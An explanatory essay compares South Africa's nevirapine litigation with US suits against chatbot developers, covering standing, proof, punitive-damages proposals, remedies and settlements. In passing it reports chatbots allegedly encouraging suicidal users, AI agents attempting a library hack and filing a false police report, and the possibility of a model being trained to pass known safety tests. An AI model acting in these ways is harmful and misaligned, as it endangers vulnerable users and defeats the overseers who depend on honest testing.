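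An American state has much less freedom because it cannot change Section 230 or the federal law on arbitration. Congress can change both, and in 2022 it let people who allege sexual assault or harassment avoid arbitration clauses they had signed. No legislature can override the First Amendment, so if judges decide that chatbot output is fully protected speech, claimants will not be able to get that ruling reversed through legislation.

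Countries outside the United States are in a better position than South Africa was in 1998. Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment applies in their courts, and the EU has already made software developers strictly liable without needing anyone's permission. The closest equivalent to TRIPS is a rule modelled on Section 230 in the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Like Section 230, it covers only information that someone else provided, so it would do little to protect a chatbot's developer.

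## Why courts struggle with speed, proof and future harm

A claimant who gets past these defences still has to prove the case, possibly after the developer has replaced the model. Proof was easier for the nevirapine applicants because their drug stayed the same throughout the case and regulators had already examined the evidence for it.

### From filing to outcome

| Case | Filed | Outcome | Time taken | How it ended |
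|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug companies v. South Africa | February 1998 | April 2001 | 38 months | Companies withdrew |
| Nevirapine | August 2001 | July 2002 | under 11 months | Final judgment |
| Hazel Tau | September 2002 | December 2003 | 15 months | Settlement |
| States v. Meta | October 2023 | August 2026 | 34 months | Settlement |
| Garcia | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 months | Settlement |
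| Raine | August 2025 | None by December 2026 | 15 months so far | Undecided |

Only the nevirapine case ended in a final ruling on the main dispute, and it was also the quickest. The table leaves out the two years the states spent investigating Meta before they sued.

The Raines may have a long wait. In July 2026 lawyers told the San Francisco judge that the coordinated suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

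The nevirapine case moved fast partly because of its procedure. South African claimants can bring an *application*, which judges decide on sworn written statements without a trial, and courts can shorten deadlines in urgent cases. The High Court ruled in under four months, and the appeal went straight to the Constitutional Court. The procedure worked because the two sides did not seriously dispute the facts, so nobody had to cross-examine witnesses.

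Incentives also affected how long cases took. The drug companies' suit relied on written statements too, but it took more than three years because the companies gained from every month the law was not in force and the government kept asking for more time.

A US judge can act quickly by granting a *preliminary injunction*, a temporary order that lasts until the trial. The claimant must usually show that they will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal judge for an injunction keeping OpenAI's products out of the state until the company made them safer. Two weeks later Hunt filed a new version of the complaint, which cancelled the request, and he never renewed it. The judge dismissed the suit that September (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025).

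### Rulings on withdrawn models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months later. Two of the six cases in the table took longer than that after filing, and people usually sue only after months of use and a serious injury. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. He died in April 2025. His parents sued that August, 15 months after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew it.

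The withdrawal does not affect the Raines' claim for damages, since a company can still owe compensation for a product it has stopped selling. It could weaken the case for an injunction, because a judge may see no point in banning a product that is no longer available. Courts are wary of that argument when the defendant stopped by choice and could start again. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o once before, in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days, after they complained.

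If an appeal court held in a GPT-4o case that a chatbot is a product, that would apply to every later model, but a jury's finding that GPT-4o had a defective design would not. A person harmed by a later model would have to show that it had the same flaw, and in California the finding would not bind OpenAI in other suits until its appeals were over. Claimants can reduce this problem by attacking features that carry over from one model to the next, as the coordinated suits do with ChatGPT's memory and flattery.

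A safer later model can even help the claimant. Since 1974 California has let people who bring strict liability claims use a manufacturer's later improvements as evidence against it, but it excludes them as proof of negligence. If judges decide that ChatGPT is not a product, the families would lose both strict liability and this evidence. A company's duty to keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit also matters, because the families' experts would need to test the old model.

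### What an AI claimant has to prove

The evidence for nevirapine came from clinical trials, which compared the babies of mothers given the drug with those of another group. Every tablet contains the same substance, so the results applied to future patients too. The applicants wanted a policy for everyone, so they never had to show that the drug would have saved a particular child. Parents who sue over a suicide, however, have to connect the chatbot to one death.

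Proof is difficult partly because the same message to a chatbot can get a harmless answer one day and a dangerous one the next. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 1% of messages about self-harm, and each reply is independent of the others. A tester who sends 50 such messages has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous replies. A user who sends 500 has a 99% chance of getting at least one. A company's clean test results and a family's record of a dangerous conversation could therefore both be accurate.

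Real conversations are harder to test than independent replies, because each reply can depend on earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, which a test made up of single questions would miss.

Nobody has set a standard for how often a chatbot may fail a suicidal user. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that judges could end up setting such standards through their rulings. The first juries would then have to rely on experts who disagree to decide what a reasonable developer does.

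The defendant holds much of the evidence. A family can often read the conversations on a dead relative's phone, but only the company has the full record of how its safety systems reacted and what its staff knew. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raines' lawyers, says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, and that self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The increase in flags is more damaging because it suggests that the system detected a growing danger. The comparison of mentions is ambiguous, since a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide.

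Suicides and violent crimes usually have several causes. In the social media cases, the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The companies have reason to want this evidence admitted, because jurors may blame the family instead. Parents who sue can therefore expect the defence to examine their household closely, and some families may decide not to sue for that reason.

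Two juries could read the same messages and reach different conclusions about ChatGPT's role in the same events. According to the Daily Journal, the state case over Stein-Erik Soelberg is about whether ChatGPT contributed to his killing his mother, while the federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide.

### How discovery and experts help

Discovery can fill some of these gaps. The families can ask for OpenAI's internal safety tests, its records of flagged conversations and its reasons for releasing a model when it did. Their lawyers can share this work in the joint proceeding, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). But companies usually hand over sensitive documents only if the other side agrees to keep them confidential, so the public may learn very little if the cases settle.

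Experts then have to determine whether a chatbot can cause this kind of harm at all, which calls for studies of many users. They also have to determine whether it did so here, which calls for a psychiatrist who has read the messages and the medical history. An engineer could replay the conversation hundreds of times, with and without a proposed safeguard. If dangerous replies fell from 30 in 200 runs to 4 in 200, that would be good evidence that a safer design was available, but it would not prove that the person would have lived. Judges can exclude an expert whose opinion rests on speculation, which may end the case.

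An Australian case shows how well this can work when the harm is simpler. Fraser and Stardust count the competition regulator's suit against the travel website Trivago as one of the few successful cases about an algorithm. Trivago advertised that it helped people find the cheapest hotel rates, but its ranking depended partly on how much the booking sites paid it. Analysis of its data showed that in about two-thirds of listings the top offer was not the cheapest. The regulator sued in August 2018 and won in January 2020, but the court did not set the penalty of 44.7 million Australian dollars until April 2022.

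### Harm spread over many people

Trivago's customers each lost a little money, and few would have sued. A regulator could add the losses together. Private claimants find this harder, and for some harms they cannot do it.

Suppose chatbots raise the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 10.5%. Among a million teenagers, 105,000 would then have depression, 5,000 of them because of chatbots. Each claimant normally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed to their illness, but on these figures the chance is under 5%. Without other evidence, all 105,000 would lose, including the 5,000 whom chatbots had harmed. New Mexico avoided this problem in its case against Meta by suing over the health of the whole population.

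Class actions help when everyone has suffered the same harm. In October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in a Californian federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data, Bernard and Hendrix report. The claim suits this form because the company presumably handled every child's data in much the same way. But federal courts require each member who receives damages to have suffered a real injury. In 2021 the US Supreme Court considered a class of 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. It allowed damages for the 1,853 whose files the credit agency had sent to other businesses, and rejected most of the rest of the claim.

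Some harms have no identifiable individual victims. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October complain of violence, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. If many people reason a little less well, society may lose a great deal, but no individual will have a medical bill to offer as evidence.

Fraser and Stardust interviewed Australian lawyers, academics and campaigners, who had similar doubts. David Lindsay, a law professor, said that public-interest suits are "necessarily looking at things after the fact" and bring only incremental change. Vicki Sentas, a legal scholar who also works on such cases, warned that litigation can make an unjust practice more secure. A company that wins a badly chosen test case can cite it against later claimants.

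### Suing before the harm happens

The nevirapine case was partly about future harm, since it would protect children not yet born. But nobody doubted that tens of thousands of babies a year would catch HIV, whereas there is no such record of catastrophes caused by AI.

Federal courts can reject claims over uncertain future harm for lack of standing. They can also find that a dispute is not *ripe*, meaning it is too early to decide because it depends on events that may never happen.

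Hunt lost on standing. Hunt had argued that AI might eliminate jobs in Hawaii, disrupt tourism and misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii gave three reasons for dismissing the suit:

- The harms were speculative. The judge went through the complaint and put the words "could", "may" and "potential" in italics.
- They were not personal to Hunt, whose expertise in AI safety did not give him a stake that other residents lacked.
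- An order against OpenAI would not remove them, because other companies could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii.

The ruling also quotes a federal judge in California who dismissed another suit over AI's risks to humanity in 2024 and reminded the claimants that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Hunt says in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI. Like many strategic litigants, he went to court because politics had failed, but federal standing rules exist partly to leave such disputes to the legislature.

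Young people who sue over climate change have met the same obstacle, although scientists understand climate risks far better than AI risks. One group challenged the US government's practice of giving future harms less weight when it compares costs and benefits, arguing that this discriminates against the young and future generations. Adler reports that the Ninth Circuit found none of the three elements of standing (*Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 2026). Another group lost in the same court over orders to increase fossil fuel production (Law360, *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal judges in California, where most of the large AI developers are based.

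People who do not yet exist cannot sue. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) asks whether lawyers who have given marginalised groups a voice could do the same for future generations, but the claimant would still have to be someone alive today.

Congress could make this easier. Hunt had relied on a 2007 Supreme Court case in which Massachusetts successfully challenged the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The judge replied that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge, and that people with such a right need not meet all the normal standards for how immediate the harm must be. An AI law that gave citizens a similar right would help future claimants, though they would still need a concrete interest of their own.

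### The nonprofits' route through state court

The four nonprofits avoided the federal standing rules by suing in a Californian state court under the Unfair Competition Law. To have standing under that law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it did not spend them only on the lawsuit. This gives the nonprofits a reasonable chance on standing. A federal court would probably have been much less receptive, since the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot "spend its way" into standing.

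The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have to show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. They object to self-improving AI systems and the development of superintelligence, among other things, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A judge would be easier to persuade if a statute clearly banned either one.

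Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) answers the charge of speculation by listing things that AI agents have already done, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the defendants' leaders, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

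The incidents are stronger evidence than a chief executive's forecast, which is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past catastrophes. The incidents show that developers sometimes lose control of their agents. But a judge would still have to make a very large inference, from incidents such as a false police report, that the same weakness could lead to mass deaths.

*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay by a non-lawyer, points out that American law is good at stopping people from repeating roughly what has already killed someone, so the argument becomes about what counts as the same behaviour. The essay suggests comparing AI development to careless work on a bridge, and mentions laws against reckless endangerment. But those are criminal laws, so a prosecutor, rather than a campaign group, would have to use them.

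Suing five developers at once also partly answers the objection that defeated Hunt, that competitors would carry on. But a Californian order would still leave Chinese developers free to continue.

### Charging developers for near misses

In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe whenever a smaller accident reveals it, instead of asking a court to stop the catastrophe.

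Ordinary damages cannot adequately deter developers from risking a large enough disaster, because the company could not pay for the harm and there might be no working court to sue in. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk.

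Weil would add the missing amount to the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, in cases where the same danger caused a smaller injury. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the expected harm would be $80 billion. If the developer could expect 100 smaller accidents from the same weakness, each successful claimant would collect $800 million on top of compensation for their own losses. The developer would then have a reason to fix the weakness before any accident happened.

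Weil also argues for treating the development of advanced AI as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, like blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. The usual test is whether the activity remains highly risky despite reasonable care and is uncommon. A developer would argue that AI is common because more than a billion people use it, but a claimant could answer that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers had a reason to check the developers' safety.

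American courts would need to change a good deal of law to adopt Weil's proposal. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Adding $800 million in punitive damages to $5 million in compensation would be a ratio of 160 to 1. Weil's supporters can reply that the Court has sometimes counted potential as well as actual harm, but it has never approved anything close to this.

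Estimating the risk is a more basic problem. At one in ten thousand, the expected harm in the example is $8 trillion, which would bankrupt any developer. At one in a billion, it is $80 million, which a large company would barely notice. Experts' estimates differ by far more than that, and a jury would have to choose among them. The scheme also fails if no smaller accidents precede the catastrophe. Like the patients' theory in the Gilead case, it could also discourage companies from studying dangers whose discovery might later count against them.

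Economists also object that developers create social benefits they cannot charge for, so developers who must pay for all the risks may hold back useful models. This is a good argument for keeping those payments modest when the danger is a wrong medical answer, but a much weaker one when the danger is the death of most of the population.

Compulsory insurance may not be enough for the largest losses. The nonprofits' complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It made reactor operators buy private insurance and later required them to pay into a shared fund if a serious accident occurred, but it also capped what the industry could owe. The cap made reactors insurable by leaving the largest losses to the public, whereas Weil wants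 AI developers to pay for such losses.

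## From a court order to changed conduct

A claimant who wins still has to make the defendant carry out the court order or settlement. The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) could do this because it had trained members in many South African communities, who kept pressing the government for years after the nevirapine ruling. Most people suing AI developers have lawyers but no such organisation, so they depend much more on the order's terms and on who checks compliance.

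### Members who understood the medicine

Mark Heywood, a founder of the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), describes its method in an account in the group's online archive. The founders distrusted professional human-rights groups, whose staff can change jobs and whose priorities can shift. They wanted poor people with HIV to press their own claims, so members had to understand the illness, the drugs and the law. The TAC's training, which it called *treatment literacy*, taught the science of HIV together with what the constitution required of the government.

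People who passed an internal exam became treatment literacy practitioners for a year. The TAC sent them to clinics, hospitals and community groups to train others, and linked them to its local branches. Heywood writes that more people started treatment and stayed on it in places with a branch than in comparable places without one. This is the organisation's judgment of its own work, but it is plausible, because patients who understand drug resistance have a good reason not to miss doses.

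In 2003 Cameron Dugmore, a member of parliament for the governing party, criticised the TAC for concentrating so narrowly on antiretrovirals. Heywood answered that people organise more readily around something they need, such as a drug that will keep them alive, than around inequality in general. The narrow focus also helped in court. The TAC worked with scientists on detailed policy proposals designed to meet the constitutional test of reasonableness, so it could show judges a workable alternative to the policy it attacked.

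The press carried the patients' stories to people who would otherwise have ignored them. Ezer and Patel, who helped fund or support many HIV cases, think lawsuits work best when a movement finds the claimants, looks after them during the case and follows up on the judgment. They also note that a lawsuit forces a government to explain itself on the record, which can help campaigners even if they lose.

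### Compliance with the nevirapine order

The Constitutional Court had declined to supervise its July 2002 order, so the campaigners checked compliance themselves. In December 2002 the TAC began contempt proceedings over Mpumalanga, a province that had been slow to supply the drug. A court can punish an official personally for contempt if they deliberately disobey an order.

The order did not cover adults who needed treatment for their own illness. In March 2003 the TAC began a civil disobedience campaign. Its members went to police stations and asked officers to charge the ministers of health and trade with culpable homicide. The cabinet approved a national treatment plan that November.

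The plan referred to an annex with a timetable, which the TAC could not obtain. The health ministry explained that the reference was an error only after the TAC sued. Without a timetable, campaigners had no official target to measure the government against, so they and other health groups set up a forum to monitor the programme.

Ezer and Patel report that access to drugs for preventing mother-to-child transmission varied widely between provinces. They also cite an estimate that programmes providing these drugs prevented 19,500 infections in 2010 alone. In KwaZulu-Natal, infant mortality fell by 57% between 2001 and 2006, and one study attributes the fall to the prevention programmes and antiretroviral treatment.

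The ruling accounts for only part of these gains. KwaZulu-Natal had started extending supply before the final ruling, and by 2010 the country had a new president and a health minister who supported treatment. In their 2009 history of the case, Amy Kapczynski and Jonathan Berger, one of the campaign's lawyers, stress its limits and attribute much of its effect to the organising around it. The order gave campaign members something specific to demand at a clinic, but it did not help clinics without testing or counselling unless somebody kept pushing the province to provide those services.

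### What Australian litigators say they need

Fraser and Stardust studied similar problems in litigation over automated decisions by interviewing twenty Australian barristers, solicitors, academics, policy advisers and consumer advocates. They started with their own contacts and asked each for further names, so the sample leans towards people in the same professional circles. The interviews are better evidence of how these lawyers choose cases than of how often the cases work.

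The lawyers mostly adapt old laws to new harms, which Min Guo, a barrister in the Robodebt class action, called "retrofitting". One litigator could find no human right that would stop the government from taking phones from people in immigration detention, so he relied on the rule that it cannot take property without a legal basis. Michael Rivette, a senior barrister, spent 14 years helping to extend the law on breach of confidence, case by case, until it covered people whose only injury was distress.

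Participants liked negligence law because it has adapted to new technologies before and doesn't require proof of intent. Its damages also attract the firms and investors who finance lawsuits. Participants were pessimistic about Australian discrimination law, where awards are small. One lawyer said it was easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist.

A defeat can also be useful. Lizzie O'Shea, a solicitor, described an abortion clinic's suit against a Melbourne council for failing to stop people harassing patients outside the clinic. The clinic lost, but politicians could no longer say that the council was responsible, which cleared the way for a law creating protected zones. A defeat for the families suing OpenAI could help similarly if it convinced legislators that existing law did not protect those families' children.

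The participants identified several things that would make such cases more effective:

- **Transparency.** People need to know that software made a decision about them, and journalists, researchers and regulators need enough documentation to spot a pattern. Lawyers then need experts who can explain the system to a judge.
- **Networks.** Complaints that look trivial one at a time can reveal a serious fault once somebody collects them. Participants suggested better complaint systems, a specialist digital legal centre, and workshops where lawyers and technologists prepare legal arguments before a suitable client appears.
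- **Funding.** Community legal centres have money for very few cases. Several participants accepted commercial funders and warned against capping their share of the proceeds too strictly.
- **Protection from costs.** In an Australian class action, the lead claimant alone risks having to pay the other side's costs, although the whole group shares any winnings. British courts can limit that risk in advance for public-interest cases.

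The Treatment Action Campaign's trained members were in the clinics and could compare what patients told them. Chatbot users sit alone at home, and usually only the developer can see that thousands of them have had the same dangerous conversation. American claimants run less risk of having to pay the other side's legal costs, because each side normally pays its own lawyers, but they too have trouble finding one another.

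### What a court or settlement can require of a developer

In May 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing chatbot companies, and two university centres published *Designing Technology Remedies*, a framework for remedies. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements over products including cigarettes, cars and phone apps. They concluded that payments alone rarely change an established business practice, because a profitable company can treat them as a cost. Tech Justice Law has an interest in seeking more than money, but the conclusion fits Meta's settlement, which costs the company about three days' revenue a year.

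| Remedy | Example for a chatbot | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Compensation for a family | Payment records |
| Warnings | A notice that the chatbot may encourage delusions | Inspect the screens, then test whether users notice and understand |
| Age limits | No emotional role-play for under-18s | Try the age check on people whose ages the tester knows |
| Design changes | No memory of intimate details between sessions | Run the same scripted conversations on each new version |
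| Audits | Outside experts review safety tests | Compare what they asked for with what they received |
| Deletion of data | Erase records collected from children | Search storage, backups and copies sent to contractors |
| Deletion of a model | Withdraw and destroy a model built on unlawful data | Check the servers and look for later models derived from it |

The framework leaves out two popular remedies, staff training and asking users to consent to a risky practice. Most federal privacy settlements include staff training, but it has not been shown to improve product design. People who see many consent requests stop reading them.

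Default settings matter far more than options because few people change them. Chapman and colleagues recommend that under-18s get chatbots without features that imitate a human, and that orders limit how chatbots store and use memories. Plaintiffs in the coordinated suits against OpenAI complain about features that both proposals address.

Age checks are among the easier remedies to test. If an auditor tried a commercial age check on 1,000 volunteers under 16, they would expect at most about 30 mistakes if it met the Meta judgment's 3% limit and about 60 if its true error rate were double that, a difference large enough to detect reliably. Recruiting volunteers who resemble the teenagers trying to get past the check is harder.

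Design changes are harder to assess because the order may outlast the product, as an order about GPT-4o would have done. A better order would state the result every later version must achieve, such as a maximum rate of dangerous replies in a fixed set of long conversations. The nevirapine order had some of this flexibility, since it let the government switch to equally good methods. But a company that knows the test conversations can train its model to pass them, so the tester would have to keep some of them secret.

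Chapman and colleagues also recommend *holdout experiments*, in which the company leaves a randomly chosen group of users out of its product changes for a long period and compares them with everybody else. If users who received a new "warmer" personality spent more time talking about self-harm than those who did not, the personality would be the likely cause. Testing a safeguard this way is more troubling, because the comparison group would have to go without it.

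Deleting a model is the most drastic remedy on the list, but it has precedents. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that contain its articles. Roberts (2026) examines that request as a question of copyright law. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy pirated copies of their books, but it did not have to destroy its models.

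A judge would probably hesitate to order a developer to delete a general-purpose model that millions of people use when only some of its training data was unlawful. The threat of deletion still gives the claimant bargaining power. Even complete deletion might leave traces of the model, because developers often train new models on the output of old ones.

### The auditor of Meta's settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram uses an independent auditor to check compliance. The auditor can see Meta's relevant data, systems and records and question its staff, but cannot see communications protected by legal privilege, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general. The full reports stay confidential, but the public gets summaries.

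The auditor can advise Meta but cannot give it orders. If the company ignores the advice, the states have to go back to court and show that it has broken the judgment, as the TAC did with Mpumalanga. The attorneys general have more money for this than the TAC had, but they can choose not to act, and outsiders who see only a summary may be unable to tell whether that choice was reasonable.

The auditor's checks last five years (Fortune, 2026), but ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* describes a decade of obligations, so some duties would continue after the checks end. According to the same article, the states gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for its model to detect users under 13. A company can hardly build such a model without children's data, but the concession weakens the usual principle that it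 must delete data it should not have collected.

Facebook's experience is a reason for caution. A 2012 privacy order required the company to get regular outside assessments. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's controls were working during a period when the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data. PwC was checking whether Facebook followed its own privacy programme, not whether users' data was safe.

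The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* makes nine recommendations for avoiding this with Meta, and calls for oversight to focus on whether the settlement measurably reduces risks to young people. Teenagers could still move to another app or lie about their age even if Meta enforced the two-hour limit perfectly. Scientific American reports that the deal includes a new foundation for research on teenagers' well-being online, which, with good data, could help show whether the settlement reduces those risks.

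Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Fortune that the settlement was weaker than his state's result. Its time limits are stricter, at roughly 60 hours a month compared with New Mexico's 90. But New Mexico has a judge's findings that Meta caused a public nuisance, and the other states gave up the chance of such findings when they settled.

### Changes made before any judgment

Chatbot companies have changed their products while facing lawsuits that no court had decided. Character.AI, the app in the *Garcia* case, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, but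 the parent is then notified.

The dates make it tempting to credit the lawsuits, but several other things happened at the same time:

| Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | | New safety features |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Reuters reveals Meta's lax internal rules on chatbots and children | OpenAI says parental controls are coming |
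| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | Federal regulators question seven chatbot companies; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches the controls |
| October 2025 | | Senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors; California passes SB 243 | Character.AI announces its ban |

The case that a lawsuit changed a developer's conduct is strongest for OpenAI. It promised the controls on the day the Raines sued and gave a launch date a week later. A company is unlikely to design such a system in a week, so OpenAI may already have been working on one, and the suit probably hastened its release.

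Character.AI announced its ban a year after Garcia sued and one day after the Senate bill appeared, citing news reports and questions from regulators. By its own account, under-18s made up fewer than 10% of its users, so it had less to lose than most companies would. Meta tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers within weeks of the Reuters report, though it faced no chatbot death suit like Garcia's, which shows that bad publicity can have this effect without such a suit.

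These pressures were not independent of the lawsuits, however. The parents who testified in the Senate included Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose lawsuits had made their children's deaths national news. The families' complaints gave journalists and senators a detailed story that included the chatbot's messages, much as the drug companies' suit gave protesters a date and a target in 2001. The lawsuits probably made all three changes more likely, though there is no good way to estimate by how much.

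The product changes were voluntary, so either company could reverse them unless a law or settlement said otherwise. SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, is more durable. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, introduced it three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
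- keep and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, without having to prove that the chatbot is a defective product. But the duties are modest. An operator can comply by reminding a depressed teenager every three hours to take a break, and the rules for minors do not apply if the operator does not know a user's age.

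### Secret settlements and public terms

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026 on confidential terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but the next family to sue cannot learn what the companies paid or whether they promised to change anything. That family can still cite Judge Conway's early ruling, though no other judge has to follow it.

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed, said that it is hard to fix systemic problems through litigation because the parties can always settle. To take made-up numbers, suppose a family has a 40% chance of winning $10 million, so its case is worth $4 million on average. The company faces 32 similar suits, and an appeal ruling against it would add $2 million to the likely cost of each, or $64 million altogether. If that ruling is also 40% likely, continuing would cost the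 company about $29.6 million on average, ignoring lawyers' fees and anything it might gain from a favourable ruling. If it settles with the family for $15 million, nearly four times what the case is worth, both sides are better off, but the people waiting for the ruling don't get one.

Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, told the same researchers that powerful defendants settle cases separately to hide a systemic problem, and that this was one reason effective litigation over Robodebt took so long.

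The drug companies' 2003 licensing settlements also set no precedent, but the campaigners published the terms so that generic manufacturers could use them. Heywood estimates that a month of standard HIV treatment cost about 4,500 rand in late 1998 and under 300 rand in 2007. Much of that fall came from cheap Indian drugs and international pressure, and the licences could help to sustain it only because other companies knew what they were entitled to. Publishing a settlement's terms can therefore achieve some of what a precedent would.

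The TAC could insist on this because it was itself a complainant. Tech Justice Law is in a weaker position when it acts for a family, because its lawyers must put the client's interests first and cannot turn down a good offer in order to get a ruling. The four nonprofits that sued AI developers in November 2026 are themselves claimants, so they could refuse secret terms.

A family could also keep the settlement amount private and publish the safety commitments, which are what matters to other users. Chapman and colleagues also recommend putting the company's internal documents in a public archive, as the American tobacco settlements of 1998 did. Researchers have used those files ever since. Florida, where Garcia sued, has a law that voids agreements to conceal a public hazard, and it might cover a chatbot settlement if a court accepted that the app was a public hazard.

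Companies also find it harder to keep claims secret through settlements as the number of claimants grows. In July 2026 Tech Justice Law and another firm sued OpenAI on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt and, unlike Adam Raine, can testify about how ChatGPT's replies affected him. OpenAI would have to settle with him, dozens of families and at least eleven states to keep every case from reaching a judgment.
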